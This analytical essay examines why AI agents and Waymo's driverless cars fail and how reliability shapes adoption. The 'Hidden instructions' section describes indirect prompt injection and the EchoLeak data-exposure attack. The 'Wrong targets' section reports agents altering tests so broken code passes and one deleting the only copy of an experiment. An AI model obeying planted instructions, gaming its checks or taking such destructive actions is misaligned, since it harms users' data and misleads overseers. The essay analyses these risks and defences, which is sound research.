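Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that the law requires, and outsiders can download the data. Peer-reviewed papers on earlier mileage used the same methods. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found a smaller advantage. Its study of about 50 million miles up to 2024 showed 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than human drivers'.

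Waymo chooses where its cars drive, but easy streets probably don't explain much of the 82%, because Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison and adjusts the human figures to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Location does greatly affect the raw crash rate. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco figures and 1.95 in the Phoenix figures.

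Location may also explain most of Waymo's latest improvement. In the Waymo figures to March 2026, its cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, about 5% fewer than in the previous edition. But the rate for human drivers also fell by about 4%, from 3.91 to 3.77. If that fall reflects a shift to safer streets, Waymo's cars hardly got better at driving.

Waymo's advantage also looks fairly stable over a longer period. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) studied its first 56.7 million miles, and Waymo summarises their results as 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. After nearly five times as many miles, the figures are 93% and 96%. Experience may still be helping, but these figures could hide it because they are running totals and include crashes that other people caused. Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes involve one vehicle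 hitting another from behind, which can happen even to a car that brakes perfectly. Crash rates are therefore a poor measure of how well the cars handle unusual situations.

The record also applies only within the limits Waymo sets. The cars drive on roads the company has already mapped, as analysts point out in Quartz (2026). None of the cities in the data gets much snow, and remote staff advise the cars in unusual situations. Lifting another limit, on freeway driving, exposed new failures. Waymo's cars began driving on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The company stopped freeway service in May 2026 because cars had tried to drive through construction sites. It recalled about 3,800 cars in June and returned to freeways in July.

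Even after the changes, three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, and a day later another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere. It then recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped when a police officer signalled, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

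A human driver would find most of these situations easy. Waymo's cars can have far fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers and still fail where people rarely do. This is because most crashes happen in ordinary traffic, where a computer that never gets tired or drunk has a big advantage.

Waymo's response to floods shows how useful restrictions can be. In April 2026, one of its empty cars drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. The software detected the hazard and slowed the car but let it continue, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*. Waymo changed its maps, tightened its weather limits and kept cars away from places prone to flash floods. It was still developing a full software fix when the Los Angeles Times published *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* in May 2026.

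Keeping a system away from nine tenths of the situations it hasn't met adds one nine of reliability, the same gain as a hundredfold increase in experience if a is 0.5. Waymo added 50.7 million miles between April and June. At that pace, it would need another 12 years to reach ten times its present mileage and 132 years to reach a hundred times. If its annual mileage doubled every year, it would need about three years and six and a half years. Mileage is only a rough measure of experience, because miles in new cities probably add more new experience than miles on familiar streets, and simulation can add rare events.

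A firm can restrict an agent in a similar way, such as by having it process only claims in familiar formats and currencies. That works less well for agents meant to take on any task. Those agents could instead ask for help when something looks unfamiliar, as Waymo's cars do, but agents are still bad at predicting when they are likely to fail.

### Missing abilities

Developers fix a model's parameters before releasing it. What an agent works out during a job stays in the text it is processing, and the agent loses it when the session ends unless the harness saves it. In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy said this lack of continual learning was one reason agents couldn't yet work like employees, since you can't just tell them something and expect them to remember it.

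Driverless cars have a similar problem. A human driver who strays into a closed lane will probably be more careful the following week, whereas Waymo's cars depend on engineers to change their software. The November incidents happened even though the company had taken corrective action after those in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. One advantage of software updates over human learning is that a good fix reaches every car in the fleet.

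An agent that makes fewer errors per step still needs to learn on the job. Suppose 2% of the decisions in a firm's accounts depend on things its staff have learned but never written down, and the agent gets all of those wrong. Even if it made no other mistakes, only 13% of its runs of 100 decisions would be free of errors. Better models would raise its score on public benchmarks but not that 13%, because the missing knowledge exists only inside the firm.

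Saved notes can fill part of the gap. An agent can record that a supplier often sends the same invoice twice and read the note before its next job. Notes are less useful for skills that are hard to put into words, such as sensing which client is about to complain. Developers can also train the next model on records of earlier work, but many firms won't share them, and the records contain mistakes the model might learn.

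Some abilities that models seem to lack may be present in a weak form that can improve. In March 2026, leading models could hardly play the games in ARC-AGI-3, which require players to discover the rules. Six months later, one model scored over 60%, which should make people cautious about calling a limit permanent. But learning a game's rules within one session is easier than retaining and building on knowledge over months of work, so success at these games is weak evidence that models will soon be able to do that.

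### Hidden instructions

An agent reads its user's request and the documents it works on as text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. Attackers can exploit this by putting orders in a web page or email that the agent will read, which is called indirect prompt injection. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers reported in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Before Microsoft fixed it, a specially written email could make the assistant expose confidential data without the user clicking on anything.

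Such attacks can do much more damage through an agent than through a chatbot. As Qi and colleagues point out, a chatbot that follows a hidden instruction may produce misleading text, while an agent with tools may run the attacker's code or send out private files.

An average error rate says little about this risk. If an input x turns up with frequency p(x), and the agent fails on it with probability e(x), then

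average error rate = Σ p(x) × e(x).

The attacker chooses x, so what matters is the highest e(x) he can find. Suppose an agent mishandles one email wording in 10,000. It is 99.99% reliable in ordinary use, but an attacker who finds the bad wording can use it in every email he sends. If a better model mishandles only one wording in 100,000, he has to search ten times as long, but that may take little effort if he can test his emails on his own copy of the agent.

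Running several copies of the agent and taking a vote won't necessarily help either, because every copy reads the same email and the attack may work on all of them.

Small gains do help when failed attempts have consequences. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the firm detects each failed attempt with probability d and then blocks the attacker for good. His chance of succeeding before the firm catches him is

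s / (s + (1 − s) × d).

If a firm detects 5% of failed attempts, an attacker who succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 17% chance of getting through before he is caught. Cutting his success rate to 0.1% reduces that chance to 2%. If the firm detects nothing and he can keep trying, he will eventually succeed at either rate.

Attacks also differ from the long tail because attackers adapt. Someone who learns that a developer has blocked one wording will look for another, whereas floods occur regardless of where Waymo's cars are weakest. Training on known attacks therefore gives less protection than a test on those attacks would suggest.

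Limits on what an agent can do offer better protection because they don't depend on the agent's judgement. An agent with no way to send data outside the firm can't email a customer list to a stranger, even if an attacker fools it completely. Qi and colleagues recommend giving agents only the permissions they need and running their tools in sealed environments, though they note that safeguards can make an agent less useful. An email assistant, for example, is less useful if it can't send email, so a more practical design might let it draft replies and require a person to approve any message to a new address.

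### Wrong targets

An agent can pass a test and still do something its user would never have allowed, like the one that freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long experiment. Training can produce this behaviour because it rewards what the developer measures. If tests are the only measure of an agent's programming, the agent earns the same reward for repairing a program as for altering the tests so that the broken program passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. A system that takes no actions can also learn the wrong target. The Yale Review describes a network from 2018 that judged photographs of skin lesions accurately but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Rulers often appeared in photographs of malignant lesions, so relying on them improved the network's score.

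Cheating also makes progress harder to measure. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks that each take a person four hours. It completes 45 honestly, passes 15 by cheating and fails the other 40. The result depends considerably on how the evaluator treats the cheating. The horizons in this table assume a constant hazard rate.

| How the evaluator treats the 15 runs with cheating | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
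|---|---|---|
| As failures | 45% | 3.5 hours |
| Leaves them out | 53% | 4.4 hours |
| As successes | 60% | 5.4 hours |

If a new model cheats more often, the last row can show progress when the agent hasn't become any better at the work.

More capable agents have less reason to cheat on tasks they can do honestly, so some of this behaviour should fade as models improve. That doesn't apply to impossible tasks, which an agent can pass only by cheating. Suppose an agent finds a way to cheat on 5% of its attempts at such a task. If the harness lets it try up to 20 times and accepts the first attempt that passes the test, there is a 64% chance that it will deliver a cheat. Retries work well against random errors, but they make this problem worse. A stronger agent may also find more ways to cheat.

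Newer models break fewer rules, which suggests that training can still reduce the problem. But Rabanser and colleagues could only count violations of written rules, and people don't write a rule for every directory an agent shouldn't delete.

### Whether training can fix all five

People who expect steady progress can reasonably argue that all five causes respond to training. Developers can generate reworded requests, simulated floods, hidden instructions and tasks with tempting shortcuts, and train models on them. Larger models may also generalise better from the same examples. On this view, most of the remaining failures are ones developers haven't worked on yet. The improvement in calibration and rule-following fits this view, as does the speed of progress on ARC-AGI-3.

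The main argument for new methods is that models generalise poorly. The Yale Review quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem. If he is right, training on some unusual cases fixes those and similar ones but leaves many others unfixed. Waymo's trouble with construction zones looks a bit like this, though the changes it made after May might simply have been poor.

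More training examples also can't fix a measure that rewards the wrong thing. If the developer can't tell whether the agent solved the task or cheated, extra training may teach the agent to cheat in ways that are harder to notice. New methods would have to give the developer better evidence of how the agent reached its result.

Researchers could test the two positions by having people write difficult cases after each model's training has finished, then comparing how fast successive models improve on those cases and on familiar tests. If they improved equally fast on both, training would seem to be teaching them something general. If they improved much faster on the familiar tests, developers would mostly be covering the long tail of unusual cases one piece at a time. Many agents still do worse when someone rewords a request, which points towards the second possibility, but rewording is only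 one kind of unfamiliarity.

### A verdict on each cause

| Cause of failure | Would steady small gains remove it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Mostly, and soonest where answers are easy to check | Voting, and training for consistency |
| Unfamiliar situations | Partly, but each further nine may take 10 to 100 times as much experience | Better generalisation, or keeping the agent to familiar work |
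| Missing abilities | Probably not, although saved notes can replace some of what is missing | A way for agents to keep learning after release |
| Hidden instructions | No, if the attacker can keep trying without being caught | Limits on what the agent can read, change and send |
| Wrong targets | Only on tasks the agent can do honestly | Better measures of success, and tests the agent can't alter |

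The conclusion about missing abilities is the least certain. An agent with a large memory and good notes might do most of what an experienced employee does without ever learning the way a person does, and developers could build such an agent through many small improvements. The conclusion that more reliability would not remove failures from hidden instructions is firmer, because attackers can still choose the input however low the average error rate becomes.

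## When a more reliable system is put to use

An agent can be worth using long before developers have fixed every cause of failure. The user has to weigh how often it succeeds against the time she needs to check its work and the harm from any mistake she misses.

### When delegating pays

Suppose that a task takes a person h minutes by hand. Explaining it to an agent takes a minutes, checking the result takes c minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If she checks every result and redoes the failures herself, the average cost in minutes is

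a + c + (1 − p) × h.

If she doesn't check, she learns of a failure only after it has done damage. Call the cost of one such failure L, also in minutes. The average cost is then

a + (1 − p) × L.

Suppose a system does a task correctly with probability p. Delegating the task takes a person time a, checking the result takes c, and doing the task by hand takes h. If the person redoes the task by hand whenever a check finds a failure, delegating with checks takes less time on average than working by hand when p is above (a + c)/h. If an unnoticed failure loses the person time L, which is longer than h, dropping the checks saves more time when the failure rate, 1 − p, is below c/(L − h).

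In this example, an hour-long task needs five minutes of explanation and 25 minutes of checking, and an unnoticed failure wastes ten hours. The table gives the average time spent or lost, in minutes.

| Success rate | By hand | Delegate and check | Delegate without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 66 | 365 |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 125 |
| 90% | 60 | 36 | 65 |
| 95% | 60 | 33 | 35 |
| 96% | 60 | 32 | 29 |
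| 99% | 60 | 31 | 11 |

Delegating starts to save her time when the system is 50% reliable, and checking its work stops saving time at about 95.4%. At that second threshold, delegating takes about 33 minutes per task on average with or without checking, so the average doesn't jump when she stops checking. Her working day does change, because the time she sets aside for each task falls from 33 minutes to five. The other 28 minutes are the average time lost to rare failures, since she loses ten hours on about one task in 22.

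Further progress also becomes more valuable to her at this point. While she still checks, one more percentage point of success saves her 0.6 minutes per task. Once she has stopped, it saves her six minutes, so an agent that keeps improving at the same pace will seem to her to be improving ten times as fast as before.

How abruptly she switches depends mostly on how long checking takes. If it takes 55 minutes, checking is never worthwhile, and she goes straight from doing everything by hand to delegating without checking once the success rate reaches about 91%. If good tests cut checking to five minutes, delegating is worthwhile from a success rate of 17%, and checking remains worthwhile up to 99.1%. When she then stops checking, the time she sets aside falls only from about 11 minutes to five. In a Stack Overflow survey that the investor Tunguz cites, 45% of developers said debugging AI-generated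 code took longer than writing code by hand. For them, checking time may be close to the 55-minute case.

Each tenfold increase in the stakes, L, adds roughly one nine to the success rate she needs before she stops checking, for example from 99% to 99.9%. This is why driverless cars took so long to enter service after their first good rides.

The formulas assume that she knows p, and she usually doesn't. To be 95% confident that an agent is above the 95.4% threshold, she would need to see about 64 successes in a row. At one task per working day, that takes three months. Many people will therefore switch later than they should, and others will switch too early after a lucky week.

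### The last bit of supervision

The formulas also count every minute of human time equally, but going from a little supervision to none is worth more than the minutes it saves. An agent might process 200 invoices every night and flag the ones it can't handle. If it can handle 99% of invoices, it gets through only 13% of nights without a flag. At 99.9%, it gets through 82% of nights, and at 99.99%, 98%.

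Each flagged invoice might take only a few minutes to fix, but someone has to be free every morning, stop other work and remember how the process runs. Cutting the flags from twenty a night to two shortens this chore, but it remains part of somebody's job until there are almost no flags. This is true even when the agent detects all its own failures.

Something similar seems to have happened with technical support at OpenAI. The company reports that several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments, but that attendance declined in 2026 and one team stopped holding sessions. It attributes this to agents, though it calls the evidence anecdotal.

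### Weak links

An agent usually does only part of a job, and the other parts can limit how much its improvement is worth. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production as a series of tasks in which one mistake can ruin the product. He named the model after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Leaving out capital, a firm with n tasks produces on average

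n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where B is output per worker if everything goes right and each q is the share of the product's value that survives that task. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5% of its value. The formula multiplies the tasks of a whole firm in the same way that task success multiplies an agent's steps.

In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives everyday examples, such as a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe or a drummer who is mostly on the beat. In Kremer's model, two mediocre cooks can't replace one good one.

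The same agent can be worth using in one firm and harmful in another. Suppose a product needs ten tasks and an agent can do one of them with a q of 0.95. In a firm whose staff have a q of 0.99 on every task, giving that task to the agent lowers the average value of the product from 90% of the maximum to 87%. In a firm whose staff have a q of 0.90, it raises the value from 35% to 37%. If wages and computing costs were equal, the firms with the most reliable staff would have reason to adopt agents last.

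Kremer also considered production in stages, where a late mistake wastes all the earlier work. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and he painted the face and hands. By the same logic, firms would give agents the early stages first and keep people for the final ones.

Economists have since applied the model to automation. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) looks at what a firm can learn from a trial. It assumes that each worker does two tasks and that equally productive workers end up in the same firm. Within a firm, workers who are better at one task must then be worse at the other, which needn't be true across the whole economy. A trial in one firm could therefore mislead people about who gains from automation elsewhere.

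Gans and Goldfarb (2026) point out in *O-Ring Automation* that a worker who hands over one task has more time for the others. Say she divides her day equally among four tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time she spends on it. If a machine takes one, she has a third more time for each of the other three, and the product of their qualities rises by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.4. She therefore gains if the machine does its task more than about 42% as well as she did. Handing over a second task is worthwhile once the machine reaches about 59%. Between those two levels, the machine can improve steadily without changing who does what. They conclude that even when the machine's quality improves smoothly, firms automate in discrete steps and may need to automate several tasks together.

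The work of checking can have the same effect. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who lets AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and then checks only the report. Giving AI another step in the chain makes the whole chain less likely to succeed but doesn't add another check. Giving that step to a person would interrupt the chain and require a second check or some manual work. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person would do more cheaply if the step stood alone.

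A small example shows how abrupt the change can be. A job has three steps that take a person 12 minutes each. Checking the AI's output takes 15 minutes, whether it has done one step or all three, and if the check fails, the AI starts again. Nobody would hand over a single step, since checking takes longer than doing it. If the AI gets each step right with probability p, the full chain costs

15 / p³

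minutes on average, compared with 36 by hand. That is 37 minutes at p = 74% and 34 minutes at p = 76%. Somewhere between those two, all three steps move to the AI at once, although the saving at first is tiny.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues tested their model against data on how people use Anthropic's AI models. Steps done by AI tended to be next to each other in the workflow, and AI was more likely to do a given step in workflows where it also did the neighbouring ones. A language model supplied the order of steps for some of this data, but the pattern also appeared in business processes that practitioners had put in order. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, a lecturer can hand over research, slides and examples to AI as one block, but a tutor gains less from handing these over because the tutor needs them in small pieces between exchanges with a student.

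### From more code to more software

Software offers the best test of weak links so far. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI privately. The table shows developers' activity after they adopted autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises, or agents that work unattended.

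| Measure | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. The researchers think that people reviewing and combining the code were the bottleneck. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for extra reviewing. With that elasticity, if the code reaching a stage grows by a factor of A and human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

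(θ × A⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3),

where θ is the percentage by which output rises when the incoming code rises by 1%. If θ is 0.5, twice as much code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%.

The gap between 180% and 30% is a little exaggerated. Unattended agents can't publish releases, so the 30% leaves out any effect they had, while the 180% includes their commits. Excluding those commits, the increase was about 140%. The release figure also covers only developers who had published releases shortly before they adopted the tool. For OpenAI's Codex, that was 3,033 of more than 41,000 people. Agents also write wordier code than people do, so lines of code overstate how much work they did.

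App stores show the same pattern at a later stage. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four marketplaces the researchers studied. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people need time to find them, and the data can't show which.

Only part of the gain reaches users, so even a sudden improvement in agents can look modest in final output, and it could take time to appear. The effect on commits was immediate, but the effect on releases built up gradually over the 30 weeks after adoption. If agents learn to review code well, review will be less of a bottleneck, and releases could then rise faster than the agents' coding skill.

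### How many sudden switches make a gradual total

Even if each user switches overnight, different users will switch at different times. In the example of the hour-long task, if users differ only in how many hours they lose to an unnoticed failure, from ten to a thousand, they will stop checking at success rates between 95.4% and 99.96%, a 111-fold range in failure rates. If the failure rate halves every four months, the last user stops checking 27 months after the first; if it halves every seven months, the gap is 48 months. With users spread evenly over that range of halvings, about 4% of them would switch each month at the faster pace, and a chart of the total number who had switched would show no jump.

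The February version of *Chaining Tasks*, by Demirer, Horton and colleagues, makes a similar argument about the economy. It shows that even when each firm needs all its steps in fixed proportions, the economy as a whole can substitute smoothly between manual and AI-assisted labour, because firms deploy the same AI differently.

Even within one company where everybody has the same tools, some groups adopt them later than others. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by December 2025 the company's average engineer was using its agent, Codex, for most of their AI use. Legal, finance and recruiting staff switched later but more quickly, reaching that point around April 2026. OpenAI measured use by the amount of text the systems produced, and an agent produces far more than a chatbot, so the figures may overstate how much people changed their habits.

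A total can still jump if many users have nearly the same threshold. Programmers often do similar work with similar tools and tests, so their thresholds are probably closer together than those of firms in general.

### Coding agents after November 2025

First-hand accounts describe a sudden change in programming in late 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that new models went from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%, calling the change "slowly, slowly, slowly, all at once", according to R&D World. His company sells these models, and he gave no measurements. Tobias Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, left a better record. Willison noticed that Lütke's public coding activity was light until November and picked up strongly from December to February. In March, Lütke had an agent run about 120 experiments on a 20-year-old piece of Shopify's software, and the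 resulting changes made it 53% faster on the benchmark he used.

Karpathy's change of mind is weaker evidence than it looks, because he judged the older and newer agents on different projects. In October he found agents unhelpful for nanochat, a small imitation of ChatGPT that he had written in about 8,000 lines of unusual code. The agents kept assuming he had done things the usual way. The dashboard that impressed him a few months later was probably a more ordinary program. A fair comparison would have tested the newer agents on nanochat too.

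Usage data are more mixed. The November 2025 revision of *Who is using AI to code?*, by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, estimated that AI was already writing 29% of Python functions in the United States. Any change then was more likely to be in how much of a job people handed over than in whether they used AI at all. AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) tracks the commits that Anthropic's Claude Code makes on GitHub, and *Agentic Much?* (2026) looks for traces of any coding agent in about 128,000 GitHub projects. The table sets their results beside OpenAI's record of agent use in its research organisation and the US Census Bureau's survey of firms.

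| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's share of public commits | 0.7% (late September 2025) | 4.5% (mid-March 2026) |
| GitHub projects with traces of coding agents | 16–23% (earlier version of the study) | 22–29% (February 2026) |
| Agent-workdays per human workday at OpenAI | below 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) |
| American firms that use AI | 18% | 22% (eight months later) |

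The first and third rows measure how much people use agents, which has grown enormously. Claude Code went from 180,000 commits a week to 2.6 million, doubling about every six weeks. The other two rows measure the share of projects or firms that use AI at all, which rose by a few percentage points. A firm that goes from asking a chatbot occasional questions to running hundreds of agents counts as one user before and after. So the Census figures are compatible with a sudden change among existing users, but they rule out a sudden rush of firms starting to use AI.

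Commit counts miss agents' work that people submit under their own names. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 77% of visible agent output to Claude Code, but warns that it counts different agents' work in different units. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays measures running time, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this time often comes from several agents at once.

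These figures don't show whether November was a turning point. The best evidence on that comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release in February 2025. The tool's effect on their commits declined and levelled off over the summer and autumn, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November. Since the group stayed the same, new users can't explain the rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang also cite a study of Cursor, another coding tool, which found that weekly messages to agents rose 44% after the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, mostly for more complex tasks.

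But the change didn't reach everybody at once. OpenAI's chart of spending on agents by its median researcher stays near zero through February 2026, three months after the supposed turning point in November. Spending reaches about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 by late August. The steepest rise began in late July, when Willison guesses staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Spending doesn't measure how many more jobs researchers delegated, because it can also rise when they use more expensive models or run more agents at once. Still, if agents had become indispensable for all programmers in November, OpenAI's researchers should have been among the first to spend money on them.

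### Why Opus 4.5 seemed so much better

Many people credit the change to Opus 4.5, yet its 80% horizon on METR's old suite was 27 minutes, no longer than those of earlier models. This is odd if people need agents to be reliable.

One answer is that 80% was the wrong threshold, because a user who checks everything can gain from an agent that succeeds half the time. The 50% horizon did rise, from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 to 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5. If METR's S-shaped curve holds and both models have an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, GPT-5 would succeed 38% of the time and Opus 4.5 53% on a four-hour programming task. If the task needs an hour of explanation and checking, the average time saved would rise from 32 minutes to 66.

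Doubling the time saved is a noticeable improvement, but a much smaller one than going from "basically didn't work" to working. The estimate is also shaky because METR's time horizons for individual models are so uncertain, and the 27-minute figure may be too low.

Better harnesses could account for some of the rest. METR ran the models in its own software, so its results would not reflect improvements that programmers got from Claude Code or Codex. The timing counts against this explanation, because Claude Code had been available since February and its effect on commits rose when the model changed. But Anthropic could have improved the harness in the same weeks, and nobody has published a test that runs old and new models in both old and new versions of it.

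Programming is also unusually easy to check. Lütke's project had 974 automated tests, so his agent could discard a bad change without asking him. Karpathy argued in April 2026 that agents had improved most in such work, partly because developers can train models on anything a test can score and partly because businesses pay well for the work. This is a good explanation of why programming changed before law or finance, but it doesn't explain why the change came when it did, because programmers had tests long before November.

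Habit might explain the date better. People who had given up on agents in the summer may have tried them again because others were enthusiastic, and then learned to write better instructions. Three well-publicised models, GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, came out within four weeks, which would have encouraged many people to try again at the same time and delivered several months of improvement at once. But the early Claude Code users had never stopped, and their output rose too. Demirer, Musolff and Yang add that autocomplete users in 2022, whose model didn't change, showed no such rise as they gained experience. That comparison is suggestive, though autocomplete takes much less skill to use than an agent.

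The model probably started the change, since that fits the timing best. Programmers could easily check its work, so they benefited from it even though it still failed often. Habit and word of mouth more plausibly explain why the change kept spreading for months than why it began. The harness's contribution is the hardest to judge, but a company could estimate it by giving programmers the November model in the previous summer's version of Claude Code.
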